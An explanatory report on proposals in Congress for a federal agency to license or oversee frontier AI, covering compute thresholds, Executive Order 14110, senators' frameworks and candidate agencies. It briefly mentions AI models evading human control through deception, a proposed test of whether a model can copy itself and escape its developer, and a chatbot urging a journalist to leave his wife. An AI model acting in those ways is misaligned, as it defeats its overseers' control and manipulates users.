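# Proposals in Congress to name a federal agency for overseeing frontier AI

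## What would a federal overseer of frontier AI do, and which bodies could do it?

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. They can write software, answer questions in biology or chemistry, and carry out long tasks with little supervision. A small number of companies build them. As of December 2026, no federal statute requires those companies to get government approval before releasing one. Members of Congress have been trying to change this since 2023, but they have disagreed about, among other things, which federal body should have the job. Some wanted a new body that would license models, others preferred the Department of Commerce, and in 2025 two senators proposed the Department of Energy.

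Which body should oversee frontier AI depends partly on what the overseer would have to do. *AI Governance at the Frontier* (Narayanan, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, divides any proposal for governing AI into four questions: why govern, what to govern, who governs, and how. It points out that the answers have to work together, since whoever governs must be able to use the available tools. An office that can keep company reports on file may be unable to find out whether a model could help someone build a weapon.

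### The tasks, from weakest to strongest

Suppose a large US company plans to release a general-purpose model to users in the United States. Training the model took 3×10^26 operations (single calculations, such as additions or multiplications), three times the level at which the bills in Congress usually begin to apply.

An overseer's most limited role would be to receive reports. A company would tell the agency that it is training a model, how the model did in the company's own safety tests, and how the company protects the model's weights (the numbers learned in training, which are needed to run the model) from theft. Reporting can continue after release. Many of the rules and voluntary frameworks for frontier AI that the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) compares in *Toward a Federal Framework* require developers to report incidents. New York's RAISE Act gives them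 72 hours, and California's deadline varies with the severity of the incident. Most of the rules and frameworks also protect whistleblowers, which gives officials a source besides the company. An agency that could only receive reports would know more than the public does, but it could not change a model or delay its release.

An overseer could also publish standards for how developers should test a model for risks such as help with biological weapons, or how closely they should guard its weights. These standards can be voluntary, spreading mainly through custom and contracts, or Congress can make them binding and attach fines.

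An agency could test the model with its own staff and its own questions. Some tests need only the access an ordinary customer has, but others need the model's weights, as the Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* explains. For those tests, the government has to host a copy of the model on machines that can keep out foreign intelligence services. Congress would also have to decide whether the company must hand the model over.

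Alternatively, the government could license private auditors, called independent verification organizations, to check developers' safety practices under the agency's supervision. Our example company would hire one from an approved list. The agency would need fewer testers of its own, but it would have to notice when an auditor is too lenient with the client who pays it.

In a pre-deployment review, a company submits its model, or a file about it, for officials to examine before release. If the officials cannot block the release, the company may go ahead on schedule whatever they conclude, though any objections would be on record.

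The strongest power is to block a model's release, and Congress can write it as a license or a veto. Under a license, the company may not release the model until the agency agrees, so an agency that is slow or short of staff delays the release. A veto lets the company go ahead unless the agency objects in time, so the same slowness would let the model through. A law could also require the license before training starts.

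This ranking is rough because a binding standard with heavy fines may constrain a company more than a review whose findings it can ignore. A single bill can also combine several of these powers.

### Which bodies could do it

Congress could create a new agency with one head, or a commission with several members like the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which it created to regulate nuclear power. Congress could write the new body's powers to fit its mission, and the body would have no older mission to balance against it. But it would start without staff, offices or secure computers.

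The Department of Commerce already contains three possible overseers. The first is the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the government's measurement and standards agency. NIST publishes voluntary technical guidance, such as its AI Risk Management Framework, and is not a regulator.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, is the government's main office for testing frontier models. The Commerce Department founded it in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed it in June 2025. CAISI works through voluntary agreements with developers, so our example company could refuse to work with it. In a memo, the Federation of American Scientists proposes expanding CAISI into a much larger center within Commerce. It also asks the White House to study whether that center would need new legal powers, such as subpoenas or guaranteed access to models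 for testing. CAISI has no basis in statute, so a Commerce secretary can reshape it at will. According to the memo, members of both chambers have introduced bills to give it one.

The third Commerce candidate is the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which controls exports of goods with military uses, including advanced AI chips. BIS already grants and refuses export licenses and punishes companies that ship without a required license, and a licensing body for AI would do the same kind of work.

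The Department of Energy runs 17 national laboratories, which own some of the world's largest supercomputers. Its National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) is responsible for the country's nuclear weapons. A tester has to know nuclear secrets to tell whether a model reveals them, and most of the people who know them work for the department or its laboratories. People disagree about how well Energy or Commerce could handle the rest of the job with its current staff and money.

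The last option is a committee of several departments. The usual precedent is the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), which the Treasury chairs and whose members include Commerce, Energy and Defense. CFIUS examines foreign investments in American companies for security risks. It can negotiate conditions with the parties, and if it finds conditions inadequate, it can refer the deal to the president, who may block it. A similar committee for AI could draw on Energy for nuclear questions and on Commerce for technical standards, but it would need several departments to agree.

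### Executive Order 14110 and the 10^26 threshold

The federal government has already tried one way of dividing this work. *Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register, 2023), which President Joe Biden signed on October 30, 2023, gave the Departments of Commerce and Energy different tasks on AI.

The Commerce Department received most of these tasks. It had 270 days to write guidelines, through NIST, for developing AI safely and for red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its flaws. It had 90 days to require reports from companies that were developing the most powerful models or intended to. The companies had to report their training plans, who held the model weights, how they protected those weights, and the results of their red-team tests. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report the clusters' locations and computing power. Commerce was also to propose rules requiring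 American cloud providers to report foreign customers who trained large models on their machines.

Energy's task was narrower and more technical. It had 270 days to plan tools and testing facilities for checking whether a model's outputs could pose nuclear, biological or chemical threats, or threats to critical infrastructure and energy security. It also had to develop guardrails against those dangers. On the scale above, the order covered reports, standards and some testing, but neither department could stop a release. Our example company could have released its model after filing the required reports.

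The order's main definition of the models it covered was based on capability. It included large general-purpose models that performed well at seriously dangerous tasks, such as making it much easier for non-experts to produce biological weapons, automating cyberattacks, or evading human control through deception. A developer can hardly know all that before training a model, but it does know how much computing it is about to buy. Biden told the Commerce secretary to set technical conditions for the reporting duty and update them regularly. Until those were set, the duty applied to any model trained using more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if it was trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA. Later bills adopted the 10^26 figure as their compute threshold.

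According to *Where have the really big AI models gone?* in the AI policy publication Transformer, a standard laptop would have to run for 30 million years to perform 10^27 operations, so it would take about three million years to reach the 10^26 threshold. The order's threshold for computing clusters was a capacity of 10^20 operations per second. A cluster of that size, running nonstop at its theoretical maximum, would reach 10^26 operations in a million seconds, or about eleven and a half days, and would finish training our example model in about five weeks.

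No model was that big in October 2023. GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model that year, took about 2.1×10^25 operations to train, according to Epoch AI, a nonprofit institute that tracks the computing behind AI models. The threshold was nearly five times that. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) lists Grok-3, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in February 2025, as the first model to pass it.

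President Donald Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, the first day of his second term, which ended the federal reporting duty. California's frontier AI law of September 2025, SB 53, uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations. Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), a law firm's summary, notes that later fine-tuning counts toward the total. The European Union's AI Act has a threshold ten times lower, at 10^25, which *Beyond Training* (2026) lists as in force.

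It is hard to establish how many models had passed 10^26 by 2026, because the leading developers seldom publish their training compute. Epoch AI's list from about mid-2025 includes two, Grok-3 at 4.6×10^26 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 at a speculative 1.5×10^26. Grok 4 followed in July 2025 with roughly 5×10^26, bringing the total to at least three, and in 2026 Epoch AI still described it as the largest known training run. Epoch AI's table of leading models from mid-2026 has no compute estimate for GPT-5.5 or Claude Fable 5, two of the strongest American models of that year. In May 2025, Epoch AI projected that about 10 models would be over the line by 2026, about 30 by the start of 2027 (with 10 and 80 as plausible extremes) and more than 200 by the start of 2030. It counts all versions built on one training run as a single model, so a regulator that counted each released version would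 have more to oversee.

At 3×10^26 operations, our example model used less training compute than either of the two Groks. A large company might release a model like it in an ordinary year, and an overseer would encounter many of them. Epoch AI estimates that the compute used in frontier training runs has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, so a fixed threshold covers more models every year unless someone raises it.

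The threshold also misses some capable models. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5, OpenAI's flagship model of August 2025, took 6.6×10^25 operations to train. That figure is speculative, but if it is right, a law whose only test was a threshold of 10^26 would not have covered GPT-5. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese model of April 2026 whose weights anyone can download, used about a tenth of the threshold. One reason is that developers have found other ways to make a model more capable, such as letting it compute for longer on each question after training. *Beyond Training* gives the example of a capability that would take 10^26 training operations in a model that answers in one pass, but perhaps only 10^24 in one that makes repeated attempts or reasons at length. The American and European rules also have a weak point in enforcement, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), because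 the regulator relies on the developer to report how much computing it used.

### How a bill moves

The revocation of Executive Order 14110 helps explain why the question went to Congress. One president can undo another's order in a day. An order that puts duties on private companies must also rest on powers that Congress has already granted. Biden used the Defense Production Act, a law on industrial supplies for national defense, to require the company reports, and an emergency-powers law for the cloud rules. Presidents still issue orders, including Executive Order 14409 on AI and cybersecurity, which the Congressional Research Service explains in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, but a lasting power to license or block models would need a statute.

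Members of Congress often begin with a framework, a published outline of the law they have in mind. It has no bill number or legal force, and nobody votes on it. A bill starts when a member introduces it in the House or the Senate and it receives a number. The chamber then refers it to the committee that handles its subject. The committee may hold hearings, amend the text and vote on whether to send it to the full chamber, but most bills end because the committee takes no action.

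A bill that leaves committee still needs time on the floor, which the majority party's leaders control. The House passes bills by simple majority. In the Senate, ending debate usually takes 60 of the 100 senators, so a bill on a disputed subject needs votes from both parties. Both chambers must pass the same text, and the president must sign it or two thirds of each chamber must vote to override a veto. Even then, a new office may have to wait for funding, because Congress generally provides it in separate spending laws.

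All of this has to happen within one Congress, which lasts two years. Any bill that has not become law by the end lapses, and sponsors who want to try again must introduce a new one. The Congress that sat in 2023 and 2024 ended on January 3, 2025. The present one ends on January 3, 2027, so bills still pending in December 2026 have about a month to become law.

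## Why did the first proposals call for a new licensing body?

Licensing became the leading idea for overseeing frontier AI on May 16, 2023, at a hearing of the Senate Judiciary Committee's subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law. ChatGPT had been public for less than six months. Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, chaired the subcommittee, and Josh Hawley of Missouri was its senior Republican. Blumenthal opened the hearing by playing a statement that ChatGPT had written, read by software trained on his floor speeches to imitate his voice.

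The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024), the official transcript, shows senators of both parties repeatedly bringing up social media. They thought Congress had left those companies alone for too long and did not want to repeat the mistake, but they also doubted that Congress could keep up with AI. Dick Durbin, the Illinois Democrat who chaired the full committee, reminded his colleagues that the Senate's founders had meant it to slow things down. Peter Welch, a Vermont Democrat, wanted an agency because he had concluded that Congress could never match the speed of technology. He pointed to the commissions Congress had created when railroads were overriding farmers' interests and when Wall Street had no rules.

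### What the witnesses asked for

Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, asked the witnesses which rules they would make if they were king or queen for a day. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said he would create an agency that licensed any AI effort above a certain scale of capabilities and could take the license away. The agency would enforce safety standards, including tests that a model must pass before release. One of his examples was a test of whether a model can copy itself and escape from its developer's computers. Independent auditors would check whether the model met the standards.

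Jon Ossoff, a Georgia Democrat, asked which models would need a license. Altman said the easiest way to decide was a threshold of training compute, which would have to change as developers found more efficient methods. He preferred a threshold based on what a model can do, such as manipulating people's beliefs or helping to create new biological agents. Biden's executive order combined the two methods that October, and most of the later bills kept the compute threshold, which a developer can apply before training starts.

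Altman did not think the models of 2023 needed a license. Mazie Hirono, a Hawaii Democrat, told him she could not picture a licensing scheme for something so vast, and that Congress could require labels on AI-generated images without one. He agreed. He said the license was for models approaching artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with roughly the full range of human abilities, and that getting there might take a long time. He was therefore asking for a regulator of future models, while most of the senators' questions that morning were about fake election information, copied songs and lost jobs.

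Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University who had founded AI companies, focused mainly on product releases. His model was the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which reviews new drugs before companies may sell them. Before releasing a product to something like 100 million users, a developer would have to make a safety case explaining why the benefits outweigh the harms, and qualified scientists from outside the company would judge it. Marcus did not want to stop research, and he thought a company could first release a system to a million or ten million people and find the problems while they were still small. After release, an agency would monitor products and have the authority to recall them.

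Durbin asked Marcus which existing agency could do all this. Marcus answered that several could do part of it, including the Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair business practices, but he wanted a new Cabinet-level organization. He thought there were so many risks, and so much information to follow, that AI should be some agency's full-time job.

Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer, opposed a new agency. She wanted Congress to regulate particular uses of AI rather than the underlying technology. The strictest rules would apply to the riskiest uses, and companies would have to test their systems for bias and other harms in those settings and publish the results. She argued that existing regulators already had authority in their own fields and that Congress should not delay action on present harms while it built a new agency. Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat,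 replied that those regulators lacked the resources and many of the legal powers they needed. Montgomery agreed. When Cory Booker, a New Jersey Democrat, pressed her, she also accepted that the country might need a specialized monitoring agency.

Hirono saw another weakness in Montgomery's plan, which was that people can use the same model to write a joke or to commit election fraud, so a regulator can't easily sort general-purpose models by use. Montgomery's approach works best where a known business makes a known kind of decision, as when an employer uses software to screen job applicants. It is less useful against a stranger who asks a chatbot for help with a pathogen, since no regulator supervises the stranger. Officials can reach only the developer in advance, which is the main reason for regulating models as well as uses.

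### The senators' own doubts

Lindsey Graham of South Carolina, the committee's senior Republican, was the senator most enthusiastic about licensing. He compared AI with nuclear power, where nobody can build a reactor without a license from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. A company that could lose its license, and therefore its business, would have a strong incentive to behave. Altman and Marcus both told him they supported a licensing agency.

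Blumenthal, who had been a federal prosecutor and then Connecticut's attorney general for 20 years, was more guarded. He said that for every success in government regulation, one could think of five failures. Congress could create ten new agencies, he said, but the companies' scientists would outmatch them unless Congress also provided money and scientific expertise.

Hawley doubted that a new agency was the answer, saying that agencies usually end up under the control of the interests they are supposed to regulate, a problem known as capture. He proposed instead that Congress give anyone harmed by generative AI a federal right to sue, alone or in a class action. Marcus objected that a lawsuit can take a decade or more, and that the law has gaps, for instance when someone produces billions of pieces of misinformation. Hawley replied that the threat of a lawsuit is powerful in itself, and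 asked how IBM would like to face one for $100 billion.

Welch asked the witnesses what could go wrong with an agency. Altman feared that it might slow American companies until China or someone else overtook them, and that it might impose burdens on small firms that only a company like his could handle. Marcus added the risk of regulatory capture, in which an agency appears to act but nothing changes except that the paperwork keeps small competitors out. Montgomery worried that a debate about agencies would distract Congress from holding companies responsible for the harm they were already doing.

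*Washington Confronts a New AI Fight* (2023), an article on the website of the technology think tank ITIF, called the licensing agency the most concrete idea from the hearing and reported that opposition was already forming.

The subcommittee's second hearing, in July, raised a more extreme danger. The New York Times' *2 Senators Propose Bipartisan Framework* (2023) reports that Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, testified that month about AI's potential to create biological weapons. This kind of risk makes Hawley's alternative look weaker. A court can award damages to someone a chatbot has defamed, but a lawsuit after an epidemic would come too late for the victims, and the company might be unable to pay. There is therefore more reason to check the model before release.

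### The Blumenthal-Hawley framework

Blumenthal and Hawley announced their framework on September 8, 2023. It combined the license that Altman and Graham had wanted with the lawsuits Hawley had wanted. Inside Privacy (2023), a law firm's blog, reported that Blumenthal called the framework a milestone and hoped to have a detailed legislative proposal by the end of the year, but it never became a bill.

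Senator Blumenthal's office published the framework, which is only a few hundred words long. It would require companies to register with an "independent oversight body" if they developed sophisticated general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, or models for high-risk situations, such as facial recognition. The high-risk category extends well beyond frontier AI. A small firm that sells face-matching software to shops might have to register, even though its model needs a tiny fraction of the computing used for GPT-4.

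To hold a license, a developer would have to give the body information about its models and maintain four programs. The senators listed these without defining them, but the terms have common meanings. Risk management is an ongoing process of identifying what could go wrong and deciding what to do about it. Pre-deployment testing is testing before release. Data governance covers how a company collects, checks and protects the data it uses. Adverse incident reporting means telling the authorities when the company's system fails or causes harm.

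All four conditions concern the company's procedures. Altman had proposed tests that a model must pass, and Marcus a safety case that outside scientists must accept. A developer with a thorough testing program could meet the framework's conditions even if its model did badly in the tests, unless the eventual law required the body to consider the results. Our example company from the previous section, with its model trained with 3×10^26 operations, would have had to register. But the framework did not specify whether the company needed the license before training or only before release, or whether the license would also cover its next model.

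The body could audit companies that applied for licenses to check their claims about the four programs. It would also report on technical developments and on AI's economic effects, including those on jobs. The senators wanted it to work with other authorities on enforcement, and they suggested that Congress consider letting state attorneys general enforce the same rules. Both senators had been attorneys general of their own states. People harmed by an AI system could sue the company themselves. Congress would make clear that Section 230, the law that shields online platforms from liability for what their users post, does not protect AI.

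The body would also set up a public database of information about models and systems, including significant incidents. Altman's proposal at the May hearing would have kept an agency and some auditors informed. With a public record, outside researchers could compare developers, and a plaintiff could find out whether a company had already seen the same failure.

The staff would work under strong conflict-of-interest rules, meant to reduce the risk of capture and limit the "revolving door", through which officials move between an agency and the companies it regulates. Such rules could have made hiring hard, because much of the relevant expertise in 2023 belonged to employees of the companies that would need licenses. Rules strict enough to stop the industry from staffing its own regulator would have kept many of them out. Staffing came up at the May hearing, when Kennedy asked Altman whether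 he would be qualified to administer the rules he was proposing. Altman said that he loved his current job and offered to send the senators the names of people who were qualified.

The framework's other proposals to Congress included export controls on advanced models and chips, notices to people dealing with an AI system, watermarks on deepfakes, and limits on generative AI for children. Some of these duties would fall on companies that use AI as well as those that develop it.

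Blumenthal and Hawley left several of the hardest choices open. They set no compute threshold, although Altman had suggested one in May, and gave only "e.g., GPT-4" to show which general-purpose models they meant. GPT-4 was trained with about a fifth of the computing specified in the later threshold of 10^26 operations, so a law that applied to every model trained with as much computing as GPT-4 would have covered many models that later bills do not. A law that applied to every model as capable as GPT-4 would have covered even more, because developers have since learned to get the same performance from less computing.

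The senators did not propose a budget, even though Blumenthal had warned in May about agencies without resources. They also did not choose between a new agency and a body inside an existing department. Their word "independent" could mean independent of the industry or of the president, and the second is harder for Congress to arrange.

### The hearing on the framework

The subcommittee took up the framework at the third hearing, on September 12, 2023. In the transcript, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2025), Blumenthal responded to colleagues who believed that the country had enough laws. He said that general rules on drug safety or airline safety do not remove the need for specific rules on medical devices or cars. He was flexible about the new entity's name, and mentioned that Connecticut already had an Office of Artificial Intelligence.

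Microsoft president Brad Smith, whose company was OpenAI's main backer, supported the license. He called it indispensable for frontier models and the riskiest applications, and compared it to a driver's license. But he did not want one agency to handle everything. He said the FDA should keep approving drugs, including those developed with AI, and would therefore need to learn how to assess AI. Blumenthal agreed that existing regulators had their own rules, and said the new entity would use, adapt and add to them.

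This division of labor partly matches Montgomery's position. A new body would examine the general-purpose model, and existing agencies would examine its uses in medicine, aviation or finance. But if a hospital's chatbot gives dangerous advice, the cause may be the hospital's software or the underlying model, and each regulator could leave the problem to the other. The framework has one sentence on cooperation with other enforcers and no rule for settling such cases.

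In an exchange with Hawley, Smith presented licensing as an alternative to trusting companies. Hawley wanted Microsoft to raise the minimum age for its Bing chatbot, which was 13, and cited a conversation in which the chatbot had urged a New York Times journalist to leave his wife. Smith replied that Microsoft had fixed the fault the next day, and that he did not want to deprive an eighth grader of help with algebra. When Hawley asked why parents should trust the company, Smith said that the framework contained a licensing obligation because he was not asking for trust, and Hawley pointed out that no such obligation existed yet.

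Woodrow Hartzog, a law professor at Boston University, thought audits, assessments and certifications were necessary but only half measures, because companies can turn them into box-checking exercises and keep a harmful business model. He wanted Congress to impose duties of loyalty and care, regulate how companies design their systems, and ban some practices, such as emotion recognition and predictive policing. He said that lawmakers who go straight to guardrails never ask whether a system should exist at all.

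Hartzog praised the framework for using many different tools, but his criticism could apply to its four programs. If the law let a licensing body refuse a company whose procedures were all in order, the body could ask whether a system should exist. Blumenthal and Hawley did not say whether it could refuse such a company.

### Two commissions for digital platforms

Other senators wanted a new regulator for digital platforms instead. At the May hearing, Welch said that he and Michael Bennet, a Colorado Democrat, would reintroduce a bill to create a commission for this purpose, and they did so that week. According to *AI risks are prompting calls for new regulatory agency oversight*, an article from the compliance news service GRIP, it was the first bill in Congress to create a federal agency for the comprehensive regulation of digital platforms. Its aims were to protect consumers and promote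 competition. In July, Graham and Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced a bill for another commission, which would license the largest platforms and could revoke a license for serious and repeated misconduct.

Supporters of these bills believed that Congress needed a specialist body to keep up with technology. But the sponsors designed their commissions mainly around companies that already served the public online, such as social networks and search engines. Such a commission might have had authority over a chatbot from Google but not over a young laboratory that had trained a powerful model and kept it in-house, even though a frontier developer can be dangerous before it has any customers. The Blumenthal-Hawley framework based oversight on the development of the model, which is why later bills on frontier AI resemble it more than they resemble the platform bills.

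### The arguments over licensing

Supporters of licensing argued that nobody can reliably predict what the next model will be able to do. The Center for AI Policy's *Strengths of Hawley and Blumenthal's Framework* (2023), an endorsement from an advocacy group, noted that even the leading companies struggled to foresee when new skills would emerge. The group expected that uncontrolled progress could bring catastrophic risks within three to ten years. If so, Congress could not leave risk management to each company. The group added that good methods for testing and risk assessment already existed, but that only the government could make everyone use them.

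Critics noticed that Altman, the best-known advocate of licensing, ran the leading AI company. Americans for Prosperity, a free-market advocacy group, warned of a "regulatory moat" for him in its commentary *Why Congress shouldn't require licenses to build AI products*. A license can protect a large company from smaller competitors because much of its cost is the same for both. The law firm Jones Day, in its client note *Senate Hearings Signal Bipartisan Drive for AI Regulation* (2023), expected extra costs for independent testing and a potentially lengthy approval process.

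Altman replied to the senators that the pressure should be on OpenAI, Google and the few others in the lead, while startups, independent researchers and open-source projects should work under lighter rules. A threshold would exempt most startups from licensing. But a newcomer that wanted to compete at the frontier would have to cross it, and would then face the approval process just as it was challenging the incumbents.

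How much this matters depends on what the license costs compared with the model. Altman said only a few companies could train frontier models anyway, because of the resources required. A firm that can pay for such a training run can probably pay for the lawyers and testers too, though a delay of several months might hurt it badly. The moat argument is stronger against the framework's other category, models for high-risk situations. Small firms can build facial recognition systems, and the framework did not exempt them.

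Regulatory capture could make the problem worse, because a regulator influenced by the largest companies may write rules that suit them. The framework's best safeguard against capture is probably its use of several enforcers, since conflict-of-interest rules cover only the oversight body's own staff. If that body were lenient with a company, a state attorney general or an injured customer could still sue the company, using the public incident database. But a developer with a valid license might have to defend the same conduct in many courts, whose judges could disagree about what the law requires.

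Open models are also difficult to license, because anyone can copy and change a model once its developer has published the weights. Revoking the license would not remove those copies, and the developer may never hear about most of the incidents it is supposed to report. A licensing body might therefore refuse permission for open release, or set conditions that only a company with full control over its model can meet. At the September hearing, William Dally, the chief scientist of the chip company Nvidia, accepted that high-risk sectors might need licensing, but he wanted AI tools to be widely available and not concentrated in a few powerful firms. He said the technology could no longer be contained, because the algorithms had been published and many models were already open.

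The Center for AI Policy saw the same facts as a reason to review models before release. It suggested that the licensing body ask every applicant which parts of its model it meant to share, with whom, and how it would keep others out. Blumenthal and Hawley had put similar questions to Meta after one of its models leaked online. Exempting small open models, as Altman proposed, avoids most of the conflict, but he admitted that a smaller model can also cause great harm.

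Altman and Dally disagreed about whether the United States could enforce any of this beyond its borders. Altman thought it had leverage, because few companies made competitive AI chips and the government had power over them. If so, it could use that power to bring other countries into a common system. Dally, whose company, Nvidia, was the most important designer of those chips, told the senators that no country or company controlled a chokepoint, in which case a strict American license would push some development abroad. Nvidia had a commercial interest in his answer, since a government that sees chips as a chokepoint is likely to restrict their sale.

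Americans for Prosperity also feared that the government could use AI licensing to control speech. In its commentary, the group asked whether TUSK, a conservative search engine, would get permission for its chatbot. The framework's four programs do not concern political opinion, and Congress could forbid the body to consider it. But "risk" and "adverse incident" can be interpreted broadly. At the May hearing, senators and witnesses had treated misinformation as one of AI's main dangers, and an official who shared that view could ask a developer to manage it as a risk. The framework does not specify the grounds on which the body may refuse a license, so a law would have to define them.

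Even sympathetic readers thought the scope was too vague. CSET, the Georgetown center that produced *AI Governance at the Frontier*, was open to the idea. Its executive director had told a House committee in June 2023 that the country might need a new agency to license AI software. But in its response to the framework, the center said Congress first had to define the kinds of safety, responsibility and harm that a license should cover.

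The Center for AI Policy wanted the bill to set specific criteria and thresholds, which the body would adjust as training methods became more efficient. Systems that clearly posed no catastrophic risk, such as software for detecting fraud or forecasting demand, would get a fast-track exemption. The group also wanted the body to examine a model's dangerous capabilities and the quality of its safeguards, which would have brought the license closer to what Altman and Marcus had described in May.

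Kennedy did not think the Senate could write such a bill yet. He said in September that most senators knew little more about AI than that it might make life much better if it did not make life worse first. He expected Congress to take small steps, and suggested starting with a short bill he had introduced with Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat, that would give consumers the right to know when a "robot" had generated what they were seeing and who owned the robot.

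## Which agencies did the Romney group consider in April 2024?

Mitt Romney, a Utah Republican, shared Kennedy's doubt. At a Senate hearing on technology and national security on September 19, 2023, he told the witnesses that he understood perhaps half of their recommendations, and that senators could not realistically turn them into a bill. In the transcript from the Senate Committee on Homeland Security & Governmental Affairs' *Romney Leads Senate Hearing on Addressing Potential Threats Posed by AI*, he said that a chief executive would start by putting one person in charge of all the threats, who would then hire the experts. He asked who that should be in Washington, and mentioned a new agency or department as well as the Department of Homeland Security, which he thought already had a lot to do.

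On April 16, 2024, Romney and Senators Jack Reed (D-Rhode Island), Jerry Moran (R-Kansas) and Angus King (I-Maine) published a framework with four options for a federal body to oversee frontier AI (U.S. Senate, 2024). They addressed it to the leaders of the Senate's working group on AI, who included Majority Leader Chuck Schumer. The framework was only a proposal, and the senators wrote that they wanted to start a dialogue. AGORA, a policy database, mistakenly labels it "enacted" in its entry *Framework to Mitigate AI-Enabled Extreme Risks* (2024).

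### Four risks and a narrow set of models

The senators' letter mentions concerns about AI other than weapons, namely disinformation, fraud, bias, privacy, elections and jobs. But the senators thought any comprehensive law should also guard against the use of AI to develop biological, chemical, cyber or nuclear weapons, and they offered their framework as an addition to proposals on other risks. They focused on weapons partly because of the number of warnings from inside the government, including from the Defense and State Departments and the intelligence agencies, and partly because of testimony at Romney's hearing that the government might lack the legal powers to respond. At least one sponsor, Senator Angus King, also knew the subject well. He co-chaired a commission on cyber defense and chaired the Armed Services subcommittee on strategic forces, according to his office's *King, Colleagues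 Unveil Bipartisan Framework to Identify, Minimize Artificial Intelligence Risks* (2024).

Much of the letter's evidence is about what models might do later. Rick Stevens, an associate director at the Energy Department's Argonne National Laboratory, had testified that a small group with powerful enough AI tools could one day develop a new chemical, biological or cyber threat in secret. The senators admitted that a dedicated person could already find much of the relevant information online, but they worried about a single tool that would gather it all and explain it to non-experts. In one of their examples, a researcher got a language model to give instructions for a dirty bomb. The first answers repeated what was widely available, but further questions produced more precise estimates.

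This evidence fits the framework's scope, since no model had yet crossed its compute threshold. The framework would cover a model only if its training took more than 10^26 operations and it was either broadly capable and general-purpose or intended by its developer for bioengineering, chemical engineering, cybersecurity or nuclear development. Our example model, trained with 3×10^26 operations, would qualify, but a smaller model that specialized in designing viruses would not, however dangerous it was. The senators did not adopt the lower threshold that Biden's executive order had set for models trained mainly on biological data, which leaves a gap in a framework about biological weapons.

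The Romney group wanted regular reviews of the threshold but did not specify who would conduct them. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2024), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that studies the dangers of smarter-than-human AI, advised the group to let the regulator change the threshold quickly. It estimated that the computing needed for a given level of capability halves about every eight months. At that rate, a capability that took 10^26 operations in April 2024 would take about 6×10^24 in December 2026, far below the threshold.

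### From the sale of computing to the release of a model

Oversight would begin with companies that sell or rent large amounts of computing for AI. They would have to report large purchases or heavy use to the overseer, and identify and vet their customers, especially foreign ones. If our example company rented a cluster for its training run, both it and the cloud provider would report the run. The overseer could then notice if a developer failed to report a run or understated its size. Biden's order had asked cloud providers for reports only when the customer was foreign.

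The developer would notify the overseer when developing a frontier model and before starting a training run, but would not have to wait for permission. It would have to build in safeguards against the four risks and follow cybersecurity standards to prevent the model from being leaked or stolen. The senators left open whether it would also have to report on these steps.

The company would need a license before releasing the model. The overseer would evaluate only whether the model had sufficient safeguards against the four risks. This partly answers Americans for Prosperity's fear that officials could use licensing to control speech, because they could not refuse a license over a chatbot's political opinions.

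The license's tier would determine how widely the company could share the model. For a low-risk model, our example company could get a license for open-source release and publish the weights for anyone to download. For a riskier model, it might get a license to serve only vetted customers, such as drug companies whose identity it had checked. The senators' other example for riskier models was "limited public use", which they did not define. It might mean a chatbot that runs on the company's own servers with some functions switched off.

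Tiers would give officials options between approving a model for everyone and refusing it altogether. But officials would find it hard to pick the right tier by looking at safeguards alone. MIRI pointed out that anyone who has a model's weights can quickly and cheaply undo its safety training. Evaluators would therefore have to find out what the model could do without that training before allowing an open release. The same model might be safe enough to offer as a chatbot but too dangerous to release for download. The framework has no deadline for the decision and no rule for a model that is too dangerous for any tier.

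### The four candidates

The senators gave each possible overseer only a few lines, and they did not rank them.

The group's interagency option was a new body modeled on CFIUS, the committee that reviews foreign investments. They argued that it could use specialists from several departments and keep those departments in contact. CFIUS's record supports part of this, because it shows that a committee of departments can handle a steady flow of cases. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS)* (2024), CFIUS reviewed 342 filings in 2023. It normally has 45 days to review a deal and, if necessary, another 45 to investigate it. The president then has 15 days to decide on any case it refers.

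The comparison is weaker on the power to refuse permission. Only the president can prohibit a deal, and presidents had done so just eight times by November 2024. Most filings are voluntary, and companies make them because clearance limits the government's power to act against the deal later. Under the senators' framework, the overseer itself would issue the license, and no developer could release a frontier model without one. Congress would have had to decide which department led the committee and what happened if Energy objected to a model and Commerce did not.

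Two days after the senators published their framework, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, released a report on how CFIUS enforces its conditions. GAO's *Foreign Investment in the U.S.* (2024) found that the number of agreements the committee had to monitor had grown about fourfold in a decade. The committee had no documented process for deciding together how to punish violations, and officials said this had made it harder to respond to some violations. Its member agencies had not coordinated their staffing either. They began to do so in 2025, but the enforcement procedures were still a draft that April. An AI committee could easily have the same trouble. If it licensed a model only for vetted customers, one of its departments would have to keep checking who those customers were.

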